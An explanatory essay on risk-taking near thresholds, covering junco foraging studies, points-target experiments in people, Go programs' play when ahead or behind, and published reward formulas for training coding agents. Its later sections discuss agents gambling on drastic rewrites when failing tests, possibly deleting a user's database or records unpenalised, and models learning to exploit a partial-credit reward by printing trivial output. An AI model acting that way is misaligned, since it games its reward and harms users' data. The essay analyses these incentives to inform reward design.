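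Caraco (1981), in *Energy Budgets, Risk and Foraging Preferences in Dark-Eyed Juncos (Junco hyemalis)*, repeated the test on four birds of a related species. At 10°C and with ten hours of light, a junco ate about 765 seeds a day to hold its weight. It ate 163 in the first 90 minutes, which left 602 to find in the remaining eight and a half hours. Caraco withheld food for one, two or four hours, then fed the bird at a set rate. After one hour without food, a bird fed 120 seeds an hour would have received 900 by the end of the day, more than the 602 it needed.

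In each experiment the bird visited two feeding stations. One always gave the same number of seeds, such as four, and the other gave one of two numbers with equal probability, such as none or eight. The bird first made 24 visits on which only one station had food, so it could learn what each offered. It then made 25 free choices, and Caraco counted a preference if the bird chose one station at least 18 times.

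| Energy budget | Seeds available in the rest of the day (602 needed) | Experiments | Preferred constant | No clear preference | Preferred variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 900 | 34 | 26 | 6 | 2 |
| Balanced | 585 | 30 | 11 | 16 | 3 |
| Negative | 270 | 20 | 0 | 1 | 19 |

The switch is clear, but the 20 experiments on a negative budget came from only three birds. Caraco tested the birds that had both budgets on the positive one first, so time in captivity changed along with the budget.

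The variable station also couldn't have saved a bird on the negative budget. Such a bird could expect to make about 68 visits, averaging four seeds each, which would leave it 332 seeds short. If it always chose the station that gave either none or eight, the standard deviation of its daily total would have been only about 33 seeds. Even eight seeds on every visit would have given it only 540. For a bird on the positive budget, the variable station was almost as safe as the constant one, because the variation would have mostly averaged out over about 225 visits. By the survival formula, both groups should have been nearly indifferent between the stations.

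Kacelnik and Bateson (1996) point out in *Risky Theories*, a review of 59 studies, that in the early junco experiments the wait before the next visit was proportional to the size of the last reward. This kept each bird's rate of intake steady whatever it chose, so a lucky run could not bring it closer to its daily requirement. The birds may have been following a rule that works in the wild, where a bird might commit to one patch of food for the rest of the day. The results are therefore evidence that hunger changes a junco's preference for variable food rewards, but not that the birds worked out which choice would keep them alive.

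The procedure also made the variable station vary in waiting time as well as in amount of food. Animals almost always prefer variable delays to constant ones, so this could have encouraged the birds to choose that station. The effect might have been stronger on a negative budget, because the feeding rate was half as high and the waits were about twice as long.

Caraco and colleagues avoided this problem in a later experiment, published in 1990. They kept the food and its timing the same and changed the temperature, because a cold bird needs more energy. Yellow-eyed juncos chose the variable option about 60% of the time at 1°C and 37% of the time at 19°C. This is better evidence for the rule than the earlier tests, although the change in preference was much smaller.

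### Why later studies often failed to find the effect

Kacelnik and Bateson found 24 studies that changed the animals' energy budgets. Of the 19 that varied the amount of food, 14 found some shift in the predicted direction, but only 8 found a complete switch from avoiding variance to seeking it. None of the studies that varied the delay before food found a convincing shift. The true success rate is probably lower, because experiments that find no effect are harder to publish. Bateson reports that a study published in 1999, which changed how much food starlings received, also failed to produce the effect.

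Body size may explain some of the failures. Many of them involved pigeons, jays, starlings or rats, which are larger than juncos. A pigeon can live for long periods at 75% to 80% of its normal weight, so one poor day doesn't put it close to a threshold. If so, these results don't count against the theory. But the researchers who varied the delay before food used only larger birds, so the review couldn't separate the effect of size from the effect of varying delay.

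Stephens's model may also be too simple, because it assumes that the bird makes one choice and keeps to it all day. In this model, a bird that is behind has less than an even chance of surviving the night whatever it does. Critics argued that animals could rarely be in that position, because few would survive for long. If the bird can choose again after each result, a lucky run can bring it back on course, and it can then stop gambling. Alasdair Houston and John McNamara added the risk of starving during the day, which makes it dangerous to gamble early. In their 1985 model, the bird should avoid variance almost all the time and seek it only near dusk, if its reserves are too low for the night. An experiment in the middle of the day could therefore find no risk-taking even if the birds behaved optimally.

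A second threshold can also change the prediction. In a 1991 model by McNamara and colleagues, an animal can reproduce once its reserves reach a certain level. An animal with enough reserves to survive the night but too few to reproduce may have reason to gamble again, so risk-taking doesn't always mean an animal is close to starvation.

There are so many models that researchers can explain almost any result afterwards. Kacelnik and Bateson regard this as a weakness, because researchers can always blame a failed prediction on the choice of model. They also doubt that the juncos in the 1990 experiment knew the odds. Each bird might have visited the variable station as few as 24 times, but it would need about 96 visits to estimate a 50% chance to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence. Learners can come to avoid an option after a few bad samples, so there is reason to distrust any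 one bird's preference. The objection is weaker for the average difference between cold and warm conditions, because chance errors should not depend on the temperature.

In a second review in 2013, Kacelnik and Claire El Mouden again found weak support for the rule. They suggested that animals' attitudes to risk are a side effect of how animals process information and have no survival value in themselves. They started from Weber's law, which holds that the smallest difference an animal can notice grows in proportion to the size of the things it compares. An animal would then remember a large reward less precisely than a small one.

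For example, suppose a bird recalls one past reward from each of two stations and picks the larger. One station gives four seeds and the other gives one or seven. If the standard deviation of the bird's memory is half of each amount, it almost always remembers a reward of one seed as smaller than the reward of four, but it often remembers a reward of seven as smaller too. The bird then chooses the variable station only about 42% of the time. If the numbers are seconds of delay and the bird picks the shorter, it chooses the variable station about 58% of the time. This fits the usual finding that animals avoid variable amounts and prefer variable delays, and the explanation doesn't require a target.

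This explanation can't account for animals that prefer variable amounts, as the hungry juncos did. Lim and colleagues argue that a theory about mechanisms doesn't rule out one about survival, and that the survival theory predicts weak preferences far from the threshold. They cite a 2000 reanalysis by Sharoni Shafir, which found that the energy budget fitted the direction of animals' preferences and Weber's law fitted their strength. Their argument explains many null results, but it makes the rule harder to refute. It also doesn't fit the dark-eyed juncos well, because their preference was most consistent when they were furthest below the requirement and gambling could help them least.

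### People with a target number of points

Benoît de Courson and Daniel Nettle have applied similar reasoning to poverty. In their desperation-threshold model, people try to keep their resources above the level that covers their basic needs. Someone just above that level should avoid risk, because a loss would be disastrous, while someone below it may find even a very risky act, such as theft, worthwhile. To test this outside a laboratory, a researcher has to find out where each person's threshold lies, but in a laboratory the experimenter can set it.

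In *Multiple Neural Mechanisms of Decision Making and Their Competition*, Kolling, Wittmann and Rushworth (2014) tested 18 adults on a task with points targets. Each played 24 blocks of eight choices between a safer option with a higher chance of winning and a riskier one worth more points. Players kept the points they won in a block only if they reached its target. The safer option had the higher average payoff in six of the eight choices, so a player who ignored the target would usually have chosen it.

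Unlike a pass/fail reward, the payoff also grew with each point above the target. Players who had already reached the target therefore had no reason to become cautious, because a failed gamble would add no points but would not reduce their total.

Kolling and colleagues defined risk pressure as the average number of points a player still needed on each remaining choice:

risk pressure = (target − points already won) / choices left in the block.

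A player who needs 300 more points with six choices left has a risk pressure of 50. After three failures, it is 100.

They then worked out how far risk pressure should change a player's choices. Their model starts from each option's average, its points multiplied by its probability. As the pressure rises, the model gives more weight to the points alone. For example, a safer option might offer a 70% chance of 100 points and a riskier one a 30% chance of 200. Their averages are 70 and 60, so a player under no pressure should take the safer one. If the player has one choice left and needs 150 points, the safer option cannot reach the target and only the points matter. To find the best weight at each stage, Kolling and colleagues simulated the rest of the block and counted any total below the target as zero.

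Players generally preferred the safer option, but they took the riskier one more often as risk pressure rose, which is the right response to the target. The effect remained after Kolling and colleagues accounted for the values of the two options (p < 0.001). When their model favoured the riskier option, players chose it more often than not, but they followed the model more reliably when it favoured the safer one. They also seemed to judge an option by adding its probability and points instead of multiplying them as the theory requires.

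Each block contained the same eight choices in a different order, so a player could face an identical pair of options when well ahead and again when far behind. The options themselves therefore can't explain the change, which supports a causal interpretation. High targets might also have discouraged players or made the stakes seem smaller, so Kolling and colleagues multiplied the points on those blocks to make the expected winnings equal at the start.

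### Keeping track of the distance to the target

The theory gives the best choice for an agent that knows how much it still needs. These experiments test whether people and animals know this, or at least respond to something that tracks it. Kolling and colleagues scanned players' brains and found that activity in the lateral frontal pole, a region at the front of the brain, rose with risk pressure whichever option the player chose. This suggests that the players were keeping track of how much they needed, although a correlation in 18 people can't show that the region caused their choices. Keeping track was also easy, because the experimenters had explained the rules and put the target on the screen.

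An animal may rely on a cue instead. In the wild, cold weather is a good sign that a bird needs more food, so birds could have evolved to take more risk in the cold. Kacelnik and Bateson note that such a bird might not respond to a food shortage at an ordinary temperature, even if it was just as far behind. It would then follow the energy-budget rule in an experiment that lowered the temperature but not in one that cut its food.

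The same difference matters for artificial agents. A coding agent that can run the unit tests learns that eight of ten pass, and it can change its method. If the tests are hidden until it submits, it has to infer how far behind it is from signs such as the difficulty of the task or the number of steps left. It could misjudge this and gamble when it is ahead or play safe when it is behind. Some demonstrations have given language models this information directly, such as the coin game in which the prompt included a player's budget and the number of rounds.

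Neither the bird experiments nor the points experiment tested whether a learner can discover from pass/fail rewards alone that a risky method is better when it is behind and worse when it is ahead. The juncos learned how many seeds each station gave, but any tendency to gamble when hungry probably came from natural selection, since a bird that dies overnight can't learn from the outcome. Kolling's players knew the payoff before they started. An agent in training would have to learn when to take risks from its own successes and failures.

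A researcher could test this as Kolling and colleagues tested people, by giving a trained agent the same task and the same methods each time and changing only the threshold. An agent that gambled equally often at every threshold would not be responding to being behind.

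## Go programs scored only on winning

In the board game Go, researchers can change the threshold for winning and keep everything else the same. Many of the strongest Go programs have also learned from a pass/fail reward that records only wins and losses. These programs can seem to gamble wildly when they are losing, but the evidence suggests that much of this was bad play that made them less likely to win.

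### Scoring, komi and tree search

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 lines by 19. At the end, each player scores a point for every intersection they occupy or surround. White also receives extra points, called komi, to offset Black's advantage of moving first. Komi is usually 7.5 under Chinese rules, and the half point prevents ties. Black therefore needs a lead of at least eight points on the board to win. The final difference in points measures performance, and komi sets the pass/fail threshold.

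A much weaker player takes Black and places several handicap stones before White's first move, and komi drops to 0.5. White then starts well behind and needs Black to make mistakes.

Since 2006, strong Go programs have mostly chosen their moves by Monte Carlo tree search. The program builds a tree of possible continuations and estimates a result at the end of each one. A move's value is the average of the results that follow from it, and the program spends more time on moves with better averages. Early programs got each result from a playout, which finishes the game with fast, partly random moves. DeepMind's AlphaGo also used a value network, a neural network that estimates the chance of winning from a position. It gave the playout and the network equal weight (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2017, *Multi-Labelled Value Networks for Computer Go*).

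### Why programs count only wins

If a program's search averaged the margin of victory instead of the number of wins, a small chance of a huge win could outweigh a likely half-point win, as Morandin, Amato and colleagues describe in *SAI*.

For example, a safe move might win by half a point 90% of the time and lose by half a point otherwise, for an average margin of 0.4 points. An aggressive move might win by 40 points 30% of the time and lose by 10 otherwise, for an average of 5 points. A program that maximises its average margin plays the aggressive move and wins 30% of its games instead of 90%.

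The same program is too cautious when it is behind. Suppose it is sure to lose by 20 points unless it tries something that will either win by half a point or lose by 60. If only winning counts, any chance of success makes the attempt worthwhile, but the average margin improves only if the attempt succeeds more than 66% of the time.

Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues (2022), in *Leela Zero Score*, tested a margin reward because they could find no published evidence for the common belief that it doesn't work. They trained a program to maximise its final score difference on a 9×9 board, and compared it with one that had learned from wins and losses. After 1.4 million games against itself, the margin program had stopped improving, and its Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, was about 1,500 points below the other program's. At that gap, the weaker player should win about one game in 5,600.

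The margin program also played fifteen games against Carlo Metta, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, and lost fourteen, despite reaching clearly winning positions several times. In balanced positions, it often lost by trying to increase its lead when a narrow win was available. It also seemed to avoid sacrificing a few stones for a better overall result. A margin reward should produce both habits, but one training run isn't enough to tell how much of the weakness came from the reward and how much from the details of the training.

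Go players want to win, and the rules give nothing extra for a large margin. The win/loss reward therefore matches the goal accurately, which is unusual. In the opening case of the coding agent, the all-tests reward only roughly matched what the program's user wanted.

### Points given away when ahead

Go programs scored only on winning often finish with small margins. Morandin and colleagues observe that these programs choose poor moves when they are ahead, and a later paper by the same group cites moves 210 and 214 of one AlphaGo game as examples.

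A program may win by a small margin for either of two reasons. It may give up points for safety, for example by conceding ten points to end a fight that it has a 3% chance of losing. A pass/fail reward should produce this caution in an agent that is ahead, and Skinner recommends the same for a basketball team in the lead. A program may also lose points for no benefit, because it expects to win whatever it does. Wu and colleagues note that tree search in general gives a program very little incentive to extend a winning position or to reduce its losses in a losing one. It isn't possible to tell from the final score which of the two happened.

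### AlphaGo's fourth game against Lee Sedol

In March 2016, AlphaGo won four of five games against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Lee won the fourth game, on 13 March, playing White. Hassabis (2016) reports in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, DeepMind's log of the match, that AlphaGo had a strong position for the first half of the game. Lee then played a brilliant move 78. AlphaGo made a mistake at move 79 and resigned after move 180.

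Demis Hassabis, who led DeepMind, tweeted during the game that the value network's estimate was around 70% at move 79 and "dived on move 87", according to WGBH's *After Three Losses, Master Go Player Scores a Win Against Computer* (2016). AlphaGo was therefore in trouble for several moves while it still estimated that it was ahead. Move 79 was a misjudgement, since a program that estimates its chance of winning at 70% has no reason to gamble.

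AlphaGo's later moves looked stranger. In *Wishful Thinking*, Kierulf, who develops the Go program SmartGo, singles out moves 87 and 161. Both were threats that Lee could easily answer, and once he did, AlphaGo had either lost points or used up chances it might have needed later. Kierulf writes that AlphaGo's play became senseless once it "no longer saw a clear path to victory".

Move 161 is a better example of play from behind than move 87, because the estimate collapsed at move 87 and Hassabis's remark doesn't make clear whether it fell before or after AlphaGo chose that move. Hassabis did not explain the strange moves at the time. Inverse's *Why Lee Sedol Finally Beat Google's AlphaGo at Go* quotes him as calling the loss "very valuable" and adding, "We're not sure what happened yet."

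### Why a losing program might play badly

AlphaGo may have been gambling sensibly. If every ordinary move loses, a threat that works once in 200 games is the best move available, and the points it loses don't matter. Strong human players do something similar. David Wu (2020) notes in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, his paper on the Go program KataGo, that strong players in many strategy games prefer simple positions when winning and complicated ones when losing.

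Complications work because a strong opponent might misjudge them, but such an opponent is very unlikely to miss an obvious threat. Wasting the threat can also remove a real chance later in the game. A move that lowers the chance of winning is a mistake under any reward that counts only wins, even if its outcomes vary widely.

Baudiš (2011) reports that tree search tends to play unreasonably in positions of extreme advantage or disadvantage, especially in high-handicap games. He says this happens because the differences between moves are small compared with the noise in the estimates. Althöfer (2012) agreed with this explanation.

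Suppose, for example, that a program has a 50% chance of winning when level and a 55% chance when one point ahead. If the chance follows a standard S-shaped curve, it is 1.8% when the program is 20 points behind and 2.2% when it is 19 behind. The program tries two moves, one of them a point better than the other, with 1,000 playouts each. In the level game, the better move gets the higher average about 99% of the time. When the program is about 20 points behind, this falls to 73%, and the program would need about 13 times as many playouts to be as reliable as in the level game. These reliability figures are the same for a lead of 20 points, so noise can also explain careless play when ahead.

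Kierulf has a different explanation. The search averages the results of the replies it tries, and the replies that ignore the threat raise the threat's value. Suppose a quiet move has a 2% chance of winning. A threat has a 1% chance if the opponent answers it and a 60% chance if the opponent doesn't. If 5% of the search goes to replies that ignore the threat, the threat averages about 4%, twice the value of the quiet move. A strong opponent will always answer, so the threat's real chance of winning is 1%. Kierulf argues that the program should assume the opponent's best reply in such cases, a method called minimax.

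This error does little harm in an even game. Suppose the quiet move has a 50% chance of winning, and the threat 45% if the opponent answers and 90% otherwise. The threat then averages about 47%, and the program still plays the quiet move. When the program is far behind, its ordinary moves all have values near zero, so a small overestimate is enough to put a useless threat first. The averaging error would therefore make the program appear to start gambling, even though its reward had not caused the change. Noise would have a similar effect, and the two could easily occur together.

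### Evidence that could separate the explanations

The most direct test is to take many losing positions in which a program chose an odd threat and play each one out repeatedly against a strong opponent, starting half of the games with the threat and half with a move that experts recommend. A sensible gamble should win at least as often as the recommended move, while a threat that came from noise or averaging should usually win less often.

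Giving the program more time would also help distinguish a sound gamble from a search error. More playouts reduce noise, and they reduce the averaging error because the search spends a smaller share of its time on bad replies. The program would still choose a sound gamble after both errors shrank. *Investigating the Limits of Monte Carlo Tree* used this method on positions that tree search handles badly, such as capturing races and close endgames. It measured whether programs found the right move, and what chance of winning they estimated, as the number of simulations rose. To separate noise from averaging, a researcher could switch the search to minimax for obvious threats only. If the useless threats stopped, averaging was probably the cause.

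Adjusting komi is another way to test whether a losing program's wild moves are good gambles. A program that is behind can evaluate positions as if komi were more favourable than it is, so that its chances seem even. If its wild moves were good gambles, this should make it lose more games, because it would play solid moves and lose narrowly. If they came from noise or averaging, it should win more games.

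### Dynamic komi

Programmers had already tried this remedy, which they call dynamic komi. Baudiš compared several versions, including one that shifts komi by all or part of the playouts' average score and another that changes it a point at a time until the program's estimated chance of winning is between 45% and 50%. His master's thesis, *MCTS se sdílením informací*, reports that dynamic komi improved his program's results against other programs. SmartGo uses it too, but Kierulf doubted that it would suit AlphaGo, whose value network estimated who was winning but not by how much.

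Wu and colleagues removed that obstacle by training a value network to estimate the chance of winning at 41 different values of komi, from −12.5 to 27.5. In one of their positions, the network estimates Black's chance at 34% with a komi of 7.5 and 51% with a komi of 3.5. If the estimate at the real komi is outside 45% to 55%, their method finds the komi that would bring it back into that range. The program then moves its pretended komi towards that value, almost all the way at the start of the game, half way at about move 162 and about 13% of the way by move 250, so that by the end it is playing for the real result.

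The test matched the new program against an earlier version, with 250 games for each condition and one second per move. In the handicap games, the new program played White, so it started behind. The table shows how often it won.

| Handicap stones | No dynamic komi | Komi shifted by playout scores | Komi from the 41-value network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.8% | 80.0% | 83.2% |
| 1 | 74.0% | 76.0% | 80.0% |
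| 2 | 50.0% | 58.0% | 57.2% |
| 3 | 30.4% | 38.0% | 41.6% |
| 4 | 10.8% | 22.0% | 18.4% |

The difference in the even games and the gains with one stone are no larger than chance would often produce. The network method's gains with three and four stones are too large to dismiss as luck. The program won more often when it aimed for a target easier to reach than a real win, so its ordinary play from behind did not give it the best chance of winning.

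Not every form of dynamic komi helped. The version that changed komi by one point at a time won only 9.2% of the four-stone games, and Wu and colleagues observed that it adjusted too slowly. When they replaced the new network with an ordinary one, the two methods in the table each won 10.4% of the four-stone games, though part of that drop was probably because the ordinary network played worse.

These results don't distinguish noise from averaging, because a more even game would reduce the harm from both. The opponent was also a weaker program, so White could play solidly and wait for mistakes. Solid play might not have that advantage against Lee Sedol.

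### SAI's value functions

SAI is a program from Morandin and his colleagues that models the chance of winning as a curve. If the program had x extra points, its chance would be

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(α + x))),

where α is its expected lead after komi and β measures how settled the result is. The earlier example of a program 20 points behind used this curve with β = 0.2.

In a second paper also called *SAI*, Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019) compare poor play at very high or low chances of winning to the "vanishing gradient" problem, in which a learning signal becomes too faint to use. The win-probability curve is nearly flat there, so good and bad moves have almost the same value. To fix this, they evaluate moves on a steeper part of the curve.

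Two settings between 0 and 1, λ and μ, control how large a bonus or penalty the program gives itself. If both are 0, it uses its real chance of winning. If both are 1, it gives itself whatever bonus or penalty would make the game even. If both are one half, it aims halfway between its real chance and 50%. At that setting, a program that is 20 points ahead with β = 0.2 has a 98.2% chance of winning but acts as if the chance were 74.1%, which means taking a penalty of about 15 points. If λ is larger than μ, the program averages its chance over the range of penalties between those set by λ and μ. A program that is behind gives itself a bonus in the same way.

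With both settings at 1, SAI tries to win every point it can, but it doesn't have the fault of the margin reward. It maximises its chance of beating a target close to its expected score, so a 60-point win counts no more than a win that beats the target by one point.

The curve has two unknowns and each game gives only one result, so the network needs to see unbalanced positions with different values of komi. SAI therefore restarted about a third of its training games from the middle, with komi changed to make the position even. On a 9×9 board, SAI beat a professional player, and it beat a professional-level player after giving up six extra points. It could also recover from very severe disadvantages, but only against weaker opponents, since a strong opponent who is far ahead may leave no winning move.

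### KataGo's bounded score bonus

KataGo adds a score term to the win/loss reward. A win is worth +1 and a loss −1, and the program also receives

c × (2/π) × arctan((x − x₀) / b),

where x is the final score difference, b is the width of the board, and x₀ is the score that the network expects at the start of each search. The weight c was 0.5 for the first two days of KataGo's 19-day training run and 0.4 after that. David Wu added the term to make KataGo more useful for analysing human games and for playing with a handicap.

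The arctangent rises steeply near zero and levels off on both sides, so extra points far from the expected score add almost nothing. On a 19×19 board with c = 0.5, finishing 10 points above the expected score adds 0.154, but going from 90 to 100 points above it adds only 0.006. The term cannot exceed 0.5. A small chance of an enormous win is therefore worth little, which removes the main fault of a margin reward. The program also has no strong reason to avoid a small chance of an enormous loss.

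Because x₀ moves with the expected score, the curve is always steepest near the likely final score. When a program is losing by 20 points, the curve still gives a loss by 19 a noticeably higher value than a loss by 21, even if the chance of winning is near zero in both cases.

The term also makes gambling from behind less attractive without ruling it out. In the earlier choice between a certain loss by 20 points and an attempt that wins by half a point or loses by 60, KataGo's reward with c = 0.5 favours the attempt only if it succeeds more than about 14% of the time. A win-only reward favours it at any chance above zero, and a margin reward only above 66%. The drawback is that KataGo will sometimes accept a slightly lower chance of winning for a better score. Near the expected score, one point is worth about 0.8 percentage points of winning chance.

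KataGo reached the strength of ELF OpenGo, a leading earlier program, with about a fiftieth of the computing, but the score term explains little of that gain. The training run combined many improvements. In one shorter comparison, a network that didn't predict the final score and who would own each point needed about 1.65 times as much training to reach the same strength. These predictions help the network learn which part of the board decided a game, which is separate from rewarding a higher score.

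### What carries over to other agents

Go gives good evidence that trained agents neglect aspects of performance that their reward doesn't measure. Several programs gave away points when they were ahead, which is when their estimates should have been most reliable. The evidence that trained agents seek variance when they are behind is much weaker. The handicap results suggest that programs like AlphaGo were playing worse than they could have, so AlphaGo's strange moves may not have been attempts to increase variance.

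Some of the weak-signal problem probably applies to language models too, because a model learns nothing from a pass/fail reward when every rollout on a task fails. The averaging error is less likely to apply, because it comes from a search that includes an opponent's bad replies, and a coding agent usually has no opponent.

The remedies also depend on features of Go that other tasks often lack. The rules define an exact score, and a developer can easily change komi or restart a game from any position. To bring the target closer for a coding agent, a developer would first need a reliable measure of partial progress.

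Go can't show whether an agent that is behind will turn to harmful methods, because the board and legal moves are fixed. When AlphaGo was losing to Lee Sedol, it could play badly but couldn't harm anything outside the game, and the points it wasted had no value once the game was lost. A coding agent that is likely to fail its tests might have permission to delete a database, which its user would still care about after the tests failed.

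## Which rewards in agent training have a threshold

The rules of Go define a win, but the developer of a coding agent has to choose what counts as success. Some developers reward only a perfect result, others reward each test passed, and many use a formula in between. This choice determines whether an agent that is behind has a reason to gamble, and adding a single term to the reward can create or remove that reason.

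Only some of these formulas are public. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google describe the training of their leading models in general terms, such as reinforcement learning and human feedback, but they generally don't publish the reward formulas, the tests behind them or the mix of tasks. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether those models earn partial credit for an incomplete repair, or whether deleting a user's file lowers their reward. Detailed reports come mostly from universities and from companies that release their models for anyone to download, such as DeepSeek, Xiaomi and NVIDIA. Many of these reports cover small models, so they are weak evidence about how the strongest agents learn.

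### Exact answers

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model R1 partly on 26,000 mathematics problems, as it reports in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). A program compared the model's final answer with a reference answer, and the reward was

r = 1 if the answers match, and 0 otherwise.

DeepSeek left out proofs because their correctness is hard to check. It used the same scoring rule for 22,000 multiple-choice science questions. Xiaomi also scores mathematics by checking the answer automatically, according to *MiMo* (2025), its report on a small reasoning model.

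Under this rule, a derivation with one slip in its last line earns 0, the same as one that is wrong throughout. If performance means progress towards a solution, the reward has its threshold at the top of the performance scale, like the all-tests reward. If the user cares only about the final answer, performance has just two values and the reward matches it.

The model still has reason to guess. DeepSeek's science questions had four to eight options each, so a blind guess earned between 0.125 and 0.25 on average, while "I don't know" earned 0. A user who acts on a wrong guess may be worse off than one with no answer, and the reward doesn't count that harm.

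### All-tests and pass-rate rewards

For code, let T be the number of unit tests and k the number that a program passes. The two basic designs are

all-tests reward = 1 if k = T, and 0 otherwise

pass-rate reward = k / T.

In the opening case, the modest fix is certain to pass eight of the ten tests. Suppose the rewrite has a 10% chance of passing all ten and otherwise passes none. The rewrite then earns 0.1 on average under either reward. The fix earns 0.8 under the pass-rate reward but 0 under the all-tests reward, so only the all-tests reward favours the rewrite, although the rewrite passes just one test on average.

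Neither reward would fall if the rewrite also wiped the customer records.

DeepCoder, an open coding model with 14 billion parameters from Agentica and Together AI, was trained with the all-tests reward. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Open, Compact Code Generator*, the model earned a reward only if its program passed all 15 of a problem's most challenging tests within 6 to 12 seconds. The developers took the tests with the longest inputs to be the most challenging. VentureBeat's *DeepCoder delivers top coding performance in efficient 14B open model* describes the same rule in outline. The time limit adds a second threshold, since a correct program that runs too slowly earns nothing.

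Xiaomi reports that DeepSeek used the all-tests reward for R1's programming problems too. *Agnostics* (Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues, 2025) used the same reward to train models in five less common programming languages, including Lua and Fortran. A model earned 1 if its program gave the right output for every example input, and 0 otherwise.

Xiaomi's main objection to this reward is that a model learns nothing from problems it never fully solves, which the pass-rate reward avoids. Li and colleagues cite Ganqu Cui and colleagues, who developed the training method PRIME, among those who have used the pass-rate reward. More recently, *MAS-OPD* (2026) used it to train language models to work in teams, where the model that writes the code earns the fraction of the reference tests that its program passes.

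Another model in the same team writes a test and has its own reward. It earns up to 0.2 for a well-formed test and up to 0.8 if the test's expected output matches the output of a known correct program. The second part doesn't depend on the coder's program, so the test writer can't earn more by writing tests that are easy for the coder to pass.

Li and colleagues also tried using the pass-rate reward for the first 256 training steps and the all-tests reward for the remaining 512. The incentive to gamble then returns for the last two-thirds of training.

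### Bonuses, levels and weights

Many developers combine partial credit with an extra payment for a perfect result. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one such reward for writing programs in the language Q:

reward = k/T, plus 2 if k = T.

With five tests, a program that passes four earns 0.8 and one that passes all five earns 3, so the fifth test is worth eleven times as much as each of the others. Under the same formula, the fix in the opening case would earn 0.8 and the rewrite 0.3, so the agent should keep the fix. But the rewrite would become the better choice once its chance of success exceeded about 27%, even though it would still pass fewer than three tests on average. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a similar jump in a puzzle reward. The model earns credit for the share of empty cells it fills correctly, and an extra-large reward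 for a complete solution.

Xiaomi took its design from the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students that awards points for each part of a problem. It had several models attempt each problem many times, then grouped the tests into difficulty levels by how many of the resulting programs passed them. It tried two scoring rules. Under the strict rule, a program earns a level's points only if it passes every test in that level and in all the easier levels. Under the soft rule, a level's points are split equally among its tests, and a program earns the share for each test it passes.

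Suppose a task has ten tests, with five easy ones worth 0.3 in total, three medium ones worth 0.3 in total and two hard ones worth 0.4 in total. A fix that fails only the two hard tests earns 0.6 under either rule. A fix that fails one easy test and one hard test also passes eight tests, but it earns 0.74 under the soft rule and nothing under the strict rule. The strict rule sets a series of thresholds, and an agent that can't pass every easy test is below all of them.

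Other developers give each test a weight. The reward is then

reward = (sum of the weights of the tests passed) / (sum of all the weights).

Li and colleagues tested this formula with higher weights for harder tests. *Beyond Binary* (2026) points out that easy tests can still outweigh hard ones if there are many of them. In its example, 95% of the model's programs pass each of 100 easy tests, and 20% pass each of 10 hard ones. A test passed by a share ρ of the programs has weight exp(−αρ), where α is a constant. With α = 1, each hard test has about twice the weight of an easy one, but the easy tests together still carry 83% of the total. *Beyond Binary* therefore divides each weight by roughly the number of tests of similar difficulty, which reduces the easy tests' share to about 32%.

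These weighted rewards have no jump, and an agent gains nothing from a fair gamble in its weighted score, but it can still gain from a fair gamble in the number of tests passed. With the adjusted weights, a program that passes exactly the 100 easy tests earns 0.32. A method that passes all 110 tests half the time, and only 90 easy ones otherwise, also passes 100 tests on average but earns an average of 0.64. Rewarding this gamble is a fault unless the user cares more about the hard tests. If those tests cover the cases that matter most, the agent is right to take the gamble.

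### Credit for programs that run

Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, went further and gave credit to programs that pass no tests at all. In their benchmark, about a quarter of the failed programs printed nothing, often because the model had computed a value and forgotten to print it. Their reward has these stages:

| What the program does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Contains a syntax error | 0 |
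| Has valid syntax | 0.2 |
| Runs without an error | 0.4 |
| Prints any output | 0.6 |
| Passes k of T tests | 0.6 + 0.4 × k/T |

A program that doesn't print anything yet faces a series of small thresholds. After those, the reward rises in a straight line with the number of tests passed, so the agent has no reason to gamble with them. The modest fix earns 0.92. The rewrite has a 10% chance of earning 1, and if it still prints something when it fails, it earns 0.6 the rest of the time, for an average of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.64.

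However, a program can earn 0.6 by printing "0" and ignoring the problem. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues tried a reward of 0.2 for programs that ran but gave a wrong answer, and dropped it because their models learned to exploit it.

Unusually, SecureCodeRL also penalises some harm directly. The complete reward is 0.6 times the score above plus 0.4 times a security score, which is 1 for clean code and falls when Bandit, a program that scans Python code for risky patterns, finds a problem. With ten tests, passing one more adds 0.024 to the complete reward, so a security problem that lowers the security score by more than 0.06 outweighs passing one more test. Because Sijwali and Saha add the two scores, the penalty also applies to programs that fail their tests. Bandit reads only the code, so it can't detect what an agent did to files while working. In a small pilot test, Bandit found no problems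 in any model's programs, so the results can't show whether the penalty works.

The table compares these designs in the opening case, with the strict rule applied to a fix that fails only the two hard tests. The last column gives the chance of success above which the rewrite is the better choice.

| Reward | Fix that passes 8 of 10 | Rewrite with a 10% chance | Rewrite is better above |
|---|---|---|---|
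| All-tests | 0 | 0.1 | 0% |
| Pass-rate plus 2 for a perfect result | 0.8 | 0.3 | 27% |
| Strict levels | 0.6 | 0.1 | 60% |
| Pass-rate | 0.8 | 0.1 | 80% |
| Stages, if a failed rewrite still prints | 0.92 | 0.64 | 80% |

### Software repair and old tests

A competition problem asks for a new program, but a coding agent usually changes existing software. The developer can then run target tests, which fail before the repair and should pass after it, and old tests, which already pass and should still pass. In the pass/fail version, the agent earns 1 if every test in both sets passes and 0 otherwise.

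*SWE-Universe* (2026) reports a pass/fail reward for software agents, with up to 200 turns per task and a script that decides whether the result passes. Its developers also applied the method to Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which they call their flagship model. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports that NVIDIA trained an agent on repair tasks with rewards that depend on test results.

Rerunning the old tests gives an agent that can complete the repair a reason not to break anything else, because a single failed old test would reduce its reward to 0. An agent that is behind and can't pass the target tests earns 0 however many old tests it breaks. It therefore faces no penalty for broken code, though it has the most to gain from a drastic rewrite.

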